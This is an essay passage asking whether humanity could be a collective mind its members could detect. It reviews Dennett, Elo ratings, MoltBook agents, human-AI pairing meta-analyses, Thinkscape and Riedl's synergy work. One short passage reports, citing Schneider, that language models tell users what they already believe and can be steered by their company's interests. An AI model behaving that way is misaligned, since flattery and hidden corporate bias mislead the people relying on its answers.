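People can also learn the shape of a thing without leaving it. In the 1780s William Herschel counted the stars in many directions and drew a map of the Milky Way with the Sun near the middle. He did not know that dust was hiding most of the galaxy from him. In 1918 Harlow Shapley worked out from the positions of distant star clusters that the Sun is far from the centre, and from the 1950s radio astronomers traced the spiral arms using radio waves, which pass through the dust. Herschel's mistake lasted for more than a century, which shows that members can be badly wrong about a whole for a long time, but other members corrected it from inside the galaxy.

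Differences in timescale could shut members out of the whole's thinking more thoroughly. If a society took three hundred years to think a thought, no citizen would live through one, just as a termite may not live to see the end of a large repair. People get round this by keeping records. Edmond Halley noticed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had followed similar paths, concluded that they were the same comet, and predicted its return in about 1758. It returned on time, sixteen years after his death. Records also help with events that are too quick to follow as they happen. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, and regulators then spent almost five months working out from the records what had happened.

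If society does think, its thinking may have speeded up. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ* describes ideas changing as they pass from person to person, and treats this as a kind of collective thought. New insights used to take decades to develop this way, but with global media they can take hours, so the FAQ concludes that the global brain has turned from an interesting analogy into something people can experience. A person can certainly follow a process that lasts only hours, but what people experience in that time is mostly a story spreading, and spreading faster doesn't make it more like thought.

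The remaining issue is the level of description, and being part of a system does not prevent someone from describing it as a whole. An official at a central bank can have a mortgage of her own and still predict that higher interest rates will bring inflation down, using a description in which no individual borrower appears. Being outside a system does not guarantee that someone will see the whole either, as Achilles found with Hofstadter's ant colony.

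### Patterns that nobody has to see

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) offers a way to tell which levels of description pick out something real. This gives a reply to a sceptic who suspects that anyone can find a mind in anything by choosing a high enough level.

Dennett starts with a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, making five black squares. A random process then changes some of the dots. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only a few dots have changed, a message such as "ten black, ten white, repeat, except for dots 57 and 88" takes far fewer. If very many have changed, the list of exceptions grows so long that the message is no shorter than the dot-by-dot list, and the squares are gone. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone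 ever thinks of that description.

Whether an observer sees the pattern depends on how it is presented and on what the observer already knows. If the same 900 bits were written out as a string of letters and digits, most people would see only a jumble. Expert chess players can accurately remember a position from a real game after a glance, but they do much worse when the pieces are placed at random. Novices find both boards equally hard. People mostly learn about their society from conversations, bills and news reports, which may be the wrong format for seeing any pattern in the whole.

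Dennett's best example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that somebody could, in principle, arrange into a working computer that plays chess against itself. Dennett quotes a calculation that this would take about ten trillion cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be about three kilometres across, and anyone far enough away to see all of it would see a hazy glow, like a galaxy. Seeing the whole screen would help only a viewer who suspected that it was playing chess. That viewer could work out White's best move and so predict what the cells would probably do, instead of calculating trillions of them through hundreds of thousands of steps.

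This supports step 4, since a real pattern can go unseen by everyone who looks at it. It also makes "cannot perceive" harder to defend. Dennett thinks the idea of a pattern that nobody could discern even in principle is close to a contradiction, because a pattern is by definition something to recognise. His observer needs a hypothesis that predicts well, and a member of society can have one, unlike a cell in the grid.

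His view also complicates step 5. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who find different patterns in the same data and bet on what will come next. Jones's pattern is simpler than Brown's but wrong more often, and both men get rich. Dennett holds that both patterns can then be real, and that in some cases no deeper fact would settle which is correct. An outside observer might likewise see one mind where the members see two hundred governments and a great many markets. If both descriptions predicted events about equally well, the outsider would have a second good description but no grounds for claiming that the members had missed the truth.

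Dennett's test also rules out a good deal. He compares ordinary psychology, which helps people constantly predict one another, with astrology, whose followers also see elaborate patterns in events. He says people have got rich by selling those patterns, but never by betting on them. So far, the idea of a single planetary mind has also done more to sell books than to produce successful predictions.

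### Recognising a better player

If a larger mind existed, a member with the right hypothesis might be able to detect it without understanding any of its thoughts. In the same way, a poor chess player can find out that a grandmaster is stronger by counting wins, even if he can't follow the grandmaster's reasoning.

If one chess player's rating is *d* points above another's, the rating formula gives the higher-rated player an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, where a win is worth one point and a draw half. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91. The people who calculate ratings adjust them whenever results differ from the expected scores, and they could do this without knowing the rules of chess.

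Counting wins against a much stronger opponent shows little about how much stronger it is, which matters for step 3. A beginner rated 1,000 should score about one point in 3,200 games against a player rated 2,400, and about one in 32,000 against a player rated 2,800. He will lose practically every game to both, so he can't learn from his own results that one of them is much better than the other. He has to watch them play each other. There is no second humanity to compare ours with, so members who found that they were dealing with something cleverer than themselves might not know whether it was slightly or vastly cleverer.

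A chess player also knows who made the moves, whereas a result in society doesn't show who produced it. Solar panels became about 90% cheaper in the 2010s through the work of German legislators, Chinese factories, Australian researchers and many others. This impressive result looks the same whether one large intelligence produced it or thousands of smaller ones influenced each other. And chess has an agreed way of winning, while nobody knows what a planetary mind would be trying to do. Kelly admits on his blog, The Technium, that "we don't know what we are looking for at the moment". He lists candidates ranging from collective thoughts to global consciousness, and suggests that the search might begin with the most modest, an organism.

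Counting correct answers works best for problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Someone with a pencil may need several minutes to find two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to make 8,051, but only a moment to check that 83 × 97 does. If a network regularly produced answers of this sort that no person or company could have found, its members could recognise its ability without knowing how it worked. Wisdom is harder to check. Good advice about how to avoid a war in forty years' time might look foolish to everyone who received it, and members who could not tell good advice from bad could not count how often the network was right.

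People can also notice a mind's strength and be wrong about what kind of mind it is. Harré and colleagues describe Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. Cicero defeated expert human players, who could see the score but exchanged messages with it without realising that it was a machine. Michael Levin, a biologist who studies intelligence in unfamiliar places such as groups of cells, asks in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Michael Levin* whether our intuitions are any good when something looks stupid and mechanical to us, or looks as though it is thinking. The Diplomacy players' intuitions were poor even though Cicero wrote to them in English.

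### Who could be the outside observer?

Dennett imagines a Martian who watches the Super Bowl through a telescope and can make sense of it only by treating the players as people with beliefs and aims. A Martian who studied the whole Earth would see human society from outside, and perhaps over a longer timescale than ours if it lived long enough. It would still have to find the right hypothesis, and there it would start well behind us because it wouldn't know what money, votes or jokes are.

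Principia Cybernetica Web expects that a global brain could tolerate a few people who stayed out of it, as hermits and tramps have always lived on the edges of society. A hermit would have an independent mind but hardly any information. To learn enough to judge what the network was doing, she would have to use it, which would make her a user like everyone else. Historians of the 23rd century would be better informed, because they could see how our century turned out, and they would have no personal stake in it. But they would depend on records that we chose to keep, and if society is one long-lived system, they would be members of it too.

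A large language model may seem to combine the advantages of all of these. Someone who reads a book a week for sixty years finishes about 3,100 books, or roughly 300 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is more than 30,000 times as much text. A model that has learned from shipping reports, medical journals and village newsletters in dozens of languages might find patterns across all of them that no human reader would live long enough to see.

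A language model would not be an outsider, though. Harré and colleagues describe language models as products of collective intelligence, since companies train them on many people's writing and refine them with many people's reactions. That text could contain a pattern that no writer intended. But much of what a society does never becomes text, including most payments and most decisions to stay at home. The text also includes the work of Teilhard and Russell, so a model's claim that a global brain exists might only repeat its training text.

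Asking the model for its opinion would therefore be a poor way to use it. According to Schneider, language models tend to tell users what they already believe, so a model's answer on whether society is a mind may well depend on what the user already suspects. She also notes that a company's interests can influence a model while the company is refining it. If Alphabet's services did form a global brain, Alphabet's own chatbot would be a questionable source on the matter.

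The model would also have the problem that Schneider describes for people. A model asked "Which of these two routes is quicker?" may be helping a father on the school run, or it may be one component of a system that tracks a suspect across a city, and the wording of the question may not show which. The model may be less able to find out than the father, who can look out of the window and ask his neighbours what they have noticed.

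A machine could be better than any person at suggesting hypotheses, because it can compare far more material. It might propose, for instance, that changes in one set of markets, laws and online arguments regularly come before changes in another, as though something were working through a problem. People could test this by checking whether the next change came when expected, without having to trust the machine's judgement or understand how it arrived at the idea.

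## What members could measure from inside

People who wonder whether they belong to a larger intelligence can start by testing groups they already know about. The easiest test is to give a group and its members the same problems and compare the scores. It is harder to find out whether a group contains information that none of its parts has, and harder still to show that it has a goal of its own.

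### Beating the best member

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, write the comparison of scores as a formula. A group shows collective intelligence when

*g*(*f*₁, …, *f*ₙ, *I*) > max *f*ᵢ(*x*)

Here *x* is a task, such as an exam question, and *n* is the number of members. *f*ᵢ(*x*) is what member *i* produces alone, and "max" is the best of these results. *I* is the interaction structure, meaning who can read and answer whom, and *g* is what the group produces under that structure. If three people score 50, 60 and 80 alone, their group passes only if it scores more than 80, which is much harder than beating their average of 63.

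Li and colleagues applied the formula to MoltBook, a social media site where more than two million AI agents post and comment without people scripting their conversations. The researchers added "probing agents" that looked like ordinary users and posted 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems in many subjects. About 98% of the posts received no comments. Four questions received a comment containing the right answer, and the discussion as a whole reached the right answer for three. The researchers also put the questions directly to two of the models that commonly power MoltBook's agents. GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%.

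Only 35 questions attracted any discussion, and on those the single models still did slightly better, answering five and seven correctly. A language model that graded the comments judged about three quarters of them superficial or irrelevant. Li and colleagues also removed the direct answers from these discussions and gave the rest to nine models as hints. Three models improved, one stayed the same and five did worse, but never by more than four questions. GPT-5.2 answered five questions correctly in one run without hints and three in another, so these changes may be due to chance.

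Easier tasks showed that much of the problem was a lack of replies. In one, a probing agent asked how many points a basketball player called Ara had scored in four years, and other probing agents mentioned in separate comments that she played 40 games a year and scored 21 points a game. Anyone who read the whole thread could calculate the answer, 40 × 21 × 4 = 3,360. Of 103 such posts, 93 received no outside comments, but 12 comments on the other 10 attempted an answer, and 11 were right. In another task, agents only had to read the last number in a count and add to it. Of 50 posts, 35 received no reply, and only 6 of the 17 comments on the other 15 continued the count correctly.

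These results reflect how rarely the agents took part more than what they could do together. Li and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not produce collective intelligence, which seems fair. This is slight evidence against Russell's idea that a new level of organisation appears once there are enough units, though two million is far short of the ten billion he had in mind.

Even if MoltBook had passed, that would have shown only that its agents answered exam questions better together. The formula also has no minimum margin, so a group could pass by one mark, whereas a superintelligence has to be far ahead in nearly every field.

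### Groups that are good at many things

In a study published in *Science* in 2010, the psychologist Anita Woolley and colleagues asked 699 people, in groups of two to five, to solve visual puzzles, brainstorm, make moral judgements and negotiate over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, much as people who do well on one part of an intelligence test tend to do well on the rest. A single statistical factor accounted for about 43% of the differences between groups. According to Li and colleagues, this factor depended more on members' social sensitivity and how they interacted than on their individual ability.

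Other psychologists disagreed. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tested 312 people and reported in 2017 that members' own intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. The same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and found the evidence for a general factor weak. In 2021, a team that included Woolley and was led by the computational social scientist Christoph Riedl published a much larger analysis of 1,356 groups from 22 studies. They found support for the factor, and found that the way a group worked together predicted its score better than its members' skills did. The larger sample makes the factor more believable, although some of the people who proposed it also worked on the 2021 analysis.

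The factor is relevant to step 3 because it concerns breadth, which most tests of groups leave out. But it compares groups only with one another, so a group could rank first and still do worse at every task than its most intelligent member would have done alone. Nobody could calculate the factor for humanity as a whole, because it describes differences between groups and there is only one humanity.

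### One person and one machine

Most experiments on people and AI working together use the smallest possible group, one person and one AI system. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 of these experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It converted their results to a common scale, Hedges' *g*, so that an experiment about X-rays could be compared with one about house prices. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, adjusted slightly for small samples.

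People working with AI did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, averaged over 370 comparisons). The typical pair therefore failed the test in the formula.

Two tasks from a single study suggest why. When people and an AI system looked for fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, the people alone 55% and the two together 69%. When they identified birds in photographs, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but the people alone managed 81% and the two together 90%. Across all the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, pairs gained when the person was the better partner (*g* = 0.46) and lost when the AI was (*g* = −0.54). A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better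 at judging when to overrule the AI.

Most of the AI systems in that analysis were not generative and are now out of date, but newer ones have not reversed the result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 420 papers on generative AI, hardly any of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters had tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures may change. Pairs in which each partner handled different parts of the work tended to do better than other pairs.

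The experiments may underestimate what practised pairs can do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers from the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 had told participants whether their answers were right. Without this feedback, it is hard to learn when to trust a machine. Pairs that received both feedback and explanations of the AI's advice tended to beat the better partner (*g* = 0.30), while pairs that received only explanations did worse than the better partner (*g* = −0.31). The first figure is based on just 24 comparisons, and the true effect could easily be zero. No experiment had varied only the feedback, so other differences between the studies might explain the contrast.

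Pairs can sometimes find answers that neither partner would find alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) reports, from data on 667 people, that GPT-4o raised people's scores by 29 percentage points and that Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, raised them by 23. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) reports that these people also improved on questions the AI could not answer by itself. Those who were better at understanding other people's perspectives gained more from the AI, though they did no better when working without it.

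AI does not always improve a capable human team. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) compared teams that were checking whether published social science results could be reproduced. Teams with AI assistance did better than teams led by AI, but not better than teams without AI.

A pair that beat both its members would be a small thinking system of the kind step 2 describes. But if pairs keep doing worse than the AI alone when the AI is the better partner, they will fail the test on more and more tasks as AI improves. The machines might then be superintelligent while the people working with them made the results slightly worse, in which case the society would only contain a superintelligence, as the chess club contained a great player.

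### Rosenberg's networked groups

Some researchers use "collective superintelligence" for groups they can assemble in an afternoon. *Collective Superintelligence* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes Thinkscape, software that lets hundreds of people hold one conversation. Discussion works best among four to seven people, because in larger groups everyone spends too long waiting to speak. Thinkscape therefore divides a large group into small ones and adds a language model to each. The model picks out the main points from its group's discussion and passes them to the models in other groups, which raise them as ordinary remarks. A good argument can reach everyone even though each person talks to only a handful of others. Rosenberg compares this to a school of fish, where a warning spreads through the whole school as each fish reacts to its neighbours.

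He reports these results.

| Task | People in each group | Networked group | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the number of gumballs in a jar | About 240 | 12% error | 55% error for the average person, 25% for pooled estimates |
| Answering IQ test questions | 35 | IQ of 128 | 100 for the median person, 115 for pooled answers |
| Choosing fantasy baseball teams, with AI agents supplying facts | 25 | 73rd percentile | 50th percentile for the average person |

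In a fourth study, groups of 75 brainstormed new uses for common objects. Most participants said Thinkscape was more productive than an ordinary chat room and produced better solutions, but this was their own opinion of the ideas.

The gains over pooled answers are impressive because they suggest that the conversation added something a vote would have missed. But none of these studies compares the group with its best member, although Rosenberg argues that groups should aim to outperform all their participants. About 3% of people have an IQ above 128, so a group of 35 drawn from the general population would contain about one such person on average. The networked group may therefore have done no better than its cleverest member would have done alone.

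A method that reliably beats the average member is useful when nobody knows who the best member is. The person who comes closest to the number of gumballs in one jar may have been lucky and may be far off on the next, so nobody could have known whose guess to use. But beating the average member is easier than beating the best one, and it isn't evidence that the group has an ability no member has.

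Rosenberg works for Unanimous AI, the company behind Thinkscape, and its researchers conducted these studies, some with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. The results may still be right, but this commercial interest is a reason to want independent replications. The studies also cover few tasks, most of which have answers that can be scored. Success on tasks involving gumballs, IQ questions and baseball is very far from collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

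Rosenberg also proposes an animated character that would speak for everything a group had said so far, so that members could question or argue with it. This would be much easier than reading ant trails, which is how Hofstadter's Anteater talks with an ant colony. But a language model can play a fluent spokesperson given the minutes of any meeting, so a good conversation with the character would not show that the group had a mind.

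### Information that no part has

A group's scores don't show how it reached them. It may have relied on one brilliant member, or its members may have supplied different pieces that were useless on their own. Information theory offers a way to tell these cases apart.

The simplest example is a staircase light with one switch at the bottom and another at the top. Flicking either switch turns the light on or off.

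| Bottom switch | Top switch | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Down | Down | Off |
| Down | Up | On |
| Up | Down | On |
| Up | Up | Off |

Suppose a light has two switches and is on when exactly one of them is up, a rule that logicians call "exclusive or". Suppose also that each switch is equally likely to be up or down, whatever the position of the other. Someone who sees only one switch learns nothing about whether the light is on, because it is on half the time whether that switch is up or down. Someone who sees both switches knows whether the light is on. This is one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and it is available only from the two switches together.

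Information of this kind is called synergistic. Riedl and Rosas recommend a method that divides what two sources reveal about a target into four parts:

total = redundant + unique to source 1 + unique to source 2 + synergistic

Two newspapers that print the same football score supply redundant information. If only one of them prints the score, its information is unique. For the staircase, the sum is 1 = 0 + 0 + 0 + 1.

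Most cases are harder to resolve, because measurements give only three equations for the four unknown parts. Researchers have to add a definition of redundancy, and different definitions give different answers. Take the judges' rule that a defendant is liable only if P and Q are both true, and suppose P and Q are independent and each is true half the time. Knowing either P or Q alone gives 0.31 bits about the verdict, and knowing both gives 0.81. A common definition sets the redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts, which here are both 0.31. That leaves no unique information and 0.81 − 0.31 = 0.50 bits of synergy. Someone might object that independent facts cannot be redundant, and set the redundancy to zero. Each 0.31 is then unique, and the synergy falls to 0.81 − 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.19 bits. Riedl and Rosas accept that no definition is best for every purpose, and advise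 researchers to check whether their conclusions hold under other definitions.

The method also becomes unmanageable for large groups, because three or more sources can overlap in many more ways than two, and the full calculation is impractical for six or more. Researchers usually study pairs or trios instead and combine the results, which can miss synergy that only appears in larger groups. Humanity has about 32 billion billion possible pairs, so anyone measuring it would have to take a small sample or treat whole countries and companies as the parts, and that choice could determine the result.

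### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in groups of ten language-model agents. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and did not know the size of the group. After each round they learned only whether their total was too high or too low.

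Agents that all think alike struggle with this task. If the target is 285 and ten agents each guess 30, the total is 300. If they all respond by guessing 28, it is 280. Ten identical whole-number guesses always add up to a multiple of ten, so the group can't reach 285 unless some agents behave differently from others.

Riedl ran 200 groups of agents under each of three sets of instructions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, they also received a persona with a name, an occupation and a personality. One agent drew on its persona's experience of "corraling cattle". In the third, agents received personas and were also told to think about what the other agents might do.

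His main measure starts with how well the group's present error, *V*, predicts its error in the next round. From this he subtracts what each agent's own guess, *X*, predicts about the same thing:

*S* = *MI*(*V*now; *V*next) − Σ *MI*(*X*now; *V*next)

*MI* stands for mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity gives about another, and Σ means the sum over all ten agents. If *S* is positive, the group's total predicts its own future better than the separate guesses do. *S* tends to be too low when agents duplicate one another. If all ten carry the same 0.3 bits, the formula subtracts 3 bits, even though the group has only 0.3 bits of distinct information.

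After correcting for bias, Riedl found that *S* tended to be positive under all three sets of instructions. The evidence comes from pooling the groups, since only about 3.5% gave a significant result individually, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. Agents that had to think about the others developed the most distinct roles, and their groups became more predictable. However, most of this predictability came from agents lining up in pairs, and adding a third agent revealed almost nothing more.

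Groups succeeded about equally often under all three sets of instructions, but Riedl found that they did better when synergy and redundancy were both high. This fits the common-sense idea that a team needs different skills and a shared aim. Agents based on Qwen3, a model that reasons at length before answering, sometimes got stuck endlessly trying to work out what everyone else would do.

A group can have plenty of synergy and still be a poor way to solve a problem. In Riedl's game, a group probably wouldn't beat a single agent, which can find any number from 1 to 500 in at most nine guesses if it is told "too high" or "too low" and halves the remaining range each time. Riedl was not trying to show that a group does better.

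The staircase light has a full bit of synergy but isn't intelligent. Riedl warns that synergy is a property of how parts relate to a whole and does not imply sophisticated thought or consciousness. Intelligent systems may still need it. Riedl and Rosas report that synergy is concentrated in the networks linked to higher thought in human brains, and in the middle layers of language models. Disabling the most synergistic parts of a model harms its performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant parts does. Finding synergy throughout world society would therefore support the claim in step 2 that humanity is more than a collection, but we still wouldn't know what the whole could do.

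### Kelly's four levels

Kevin Kelly has tried to make the idea of a global superorganism testable. In The Technium's *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism*, written around the time of the October 2008 financial crash, he proposes that all the world's connected computers form a superorganism with behaviour of its own. He calls it the One Machine and describes four levels it might reach.

| Level | Evidence Kelly offers | What he predicts |
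|---|---|---|
| 1. A manufactured superorganism | It has a boundary (a device is either online or not), uses energy and grows | It will keep growing, and its power use per kilogram will approach that of living things |
| 2. An autonomous one | Internet traffic shows patterns typical of systems with feedback | More such patterns, and more automatic control of traffic, within a decade |
| 3. An autonomous, smart one | Google has learned to spell from its users, and large computing companies attract energy, talent and money | It will learn more languages, handle more of our money and become harder to turn off |
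| 4. An autonomous, conscious one | Little so far, though researchers could not explain about 5% of the malformed data packets in one study | It will develop a map of itself that helps to control it |

Kelly suspected that the One Machine had passed through the first two levels and was entering the third. He said clearly what he expected, and some of it has happened. Google was learning dozens of languages when he wrote and now translates more than 200.

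But most of Kelly's predictions would have come true without a superorganism. Companies that compete for customers will add languages and handle more payments whether or not they are part of something larger. Internet traffic has the pattern he describes partly because people send many small files and a few enormous ones. He also mentions attacks in which up to a million hijacked computers flood a target with messages. A person with a master computer orders these attacks, even though they look like the behaviour of a huge creature. To test the hypothesis, Kelly would need to predict something that competing companies and ordinary users would be unlikely to produce by themselves.

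His fourth level contains a better test. If the One Machine has a map of itself, he suggests, then disturbing the map should disturb the rest of the system. The internet arguably passed this test in February 2008. Its routers keep tables of which networks can deliver data to which addresses, and together these tables form a map of the internet. When Pakistan's telecommunications company tried to block YouTube inside the country, it accidentally announced itself to other networks as the best route to the site. They accepted the route, and much of the world lost access to YouTube for about two hours.

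The internet's routing tables can be wrong, as a self-model must be able to be, and they control what the system does. But few people would infer that the internet is conscious, because engineers designed the tables to deliver data and they represent little beyond what that requires.

The Technium is also unclear about whether people belong to this superorganism. Kelly defines the One Machine as a collection of computers, but he describes its intelligence as half human because it learns from billions of users. Those users would not be part of the machine if all they did was teach it.

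### Goals that nobody holds

Kelly counts a system's control over its own goals as one sign that it is autonomous. He says the large computing companies together want money above all, but their shareholders want money too, so the goal does not belong only to the whole. Better evidence would be a goal that no member holds and that persists as members come and go.

The growth of computing power is a weaker candidate than it looks, because the members held this goal openly. The industry published roadmaps that set out what each company would have to achieve and by when. Chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years for decades, while generations of engineers retired and many firms disappeared.

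When a city widens a congested motorway, more people drive on it, and within a few years it is often congested again, even though the drivers change over time and none of them wants a jam. An outside observer might conclude that the city was trying to stay congested.

The Martian could test whether something wants the jams by making them harder to produce. In 2006 Stockholm began charging drivers to enter and leave the city centre, and traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth and largely stayed down. Something that wanted jams would have looked for a way round the charge, as a hungry rat looks for another way to the food when someone blocks its usual path. Jams had come back on widened roads only because the widening made driving more attractive to each driver, and the charge had the opposite effect.

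Members could apply the same test to any goal they suspected their society of having. They would block the usual way of reaching it and see whether the society found another without anyone in it trying to. They would also have to rule out explanations based on what individuals wanted, as List's standard for group agents requires. The test would be slow. Deliberately disrupting something as large as world trade would also be expensive and probably unethical, so in practice members would have to wait for wars, epidemics or blocked canals to disrupt it.

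A society that passed would have something like agency. That would be a remarkable discovery, but the society might still be rather stupid. A bacterium can't do arithmetic, yet it swims towards food and changes course when conditions get worse.
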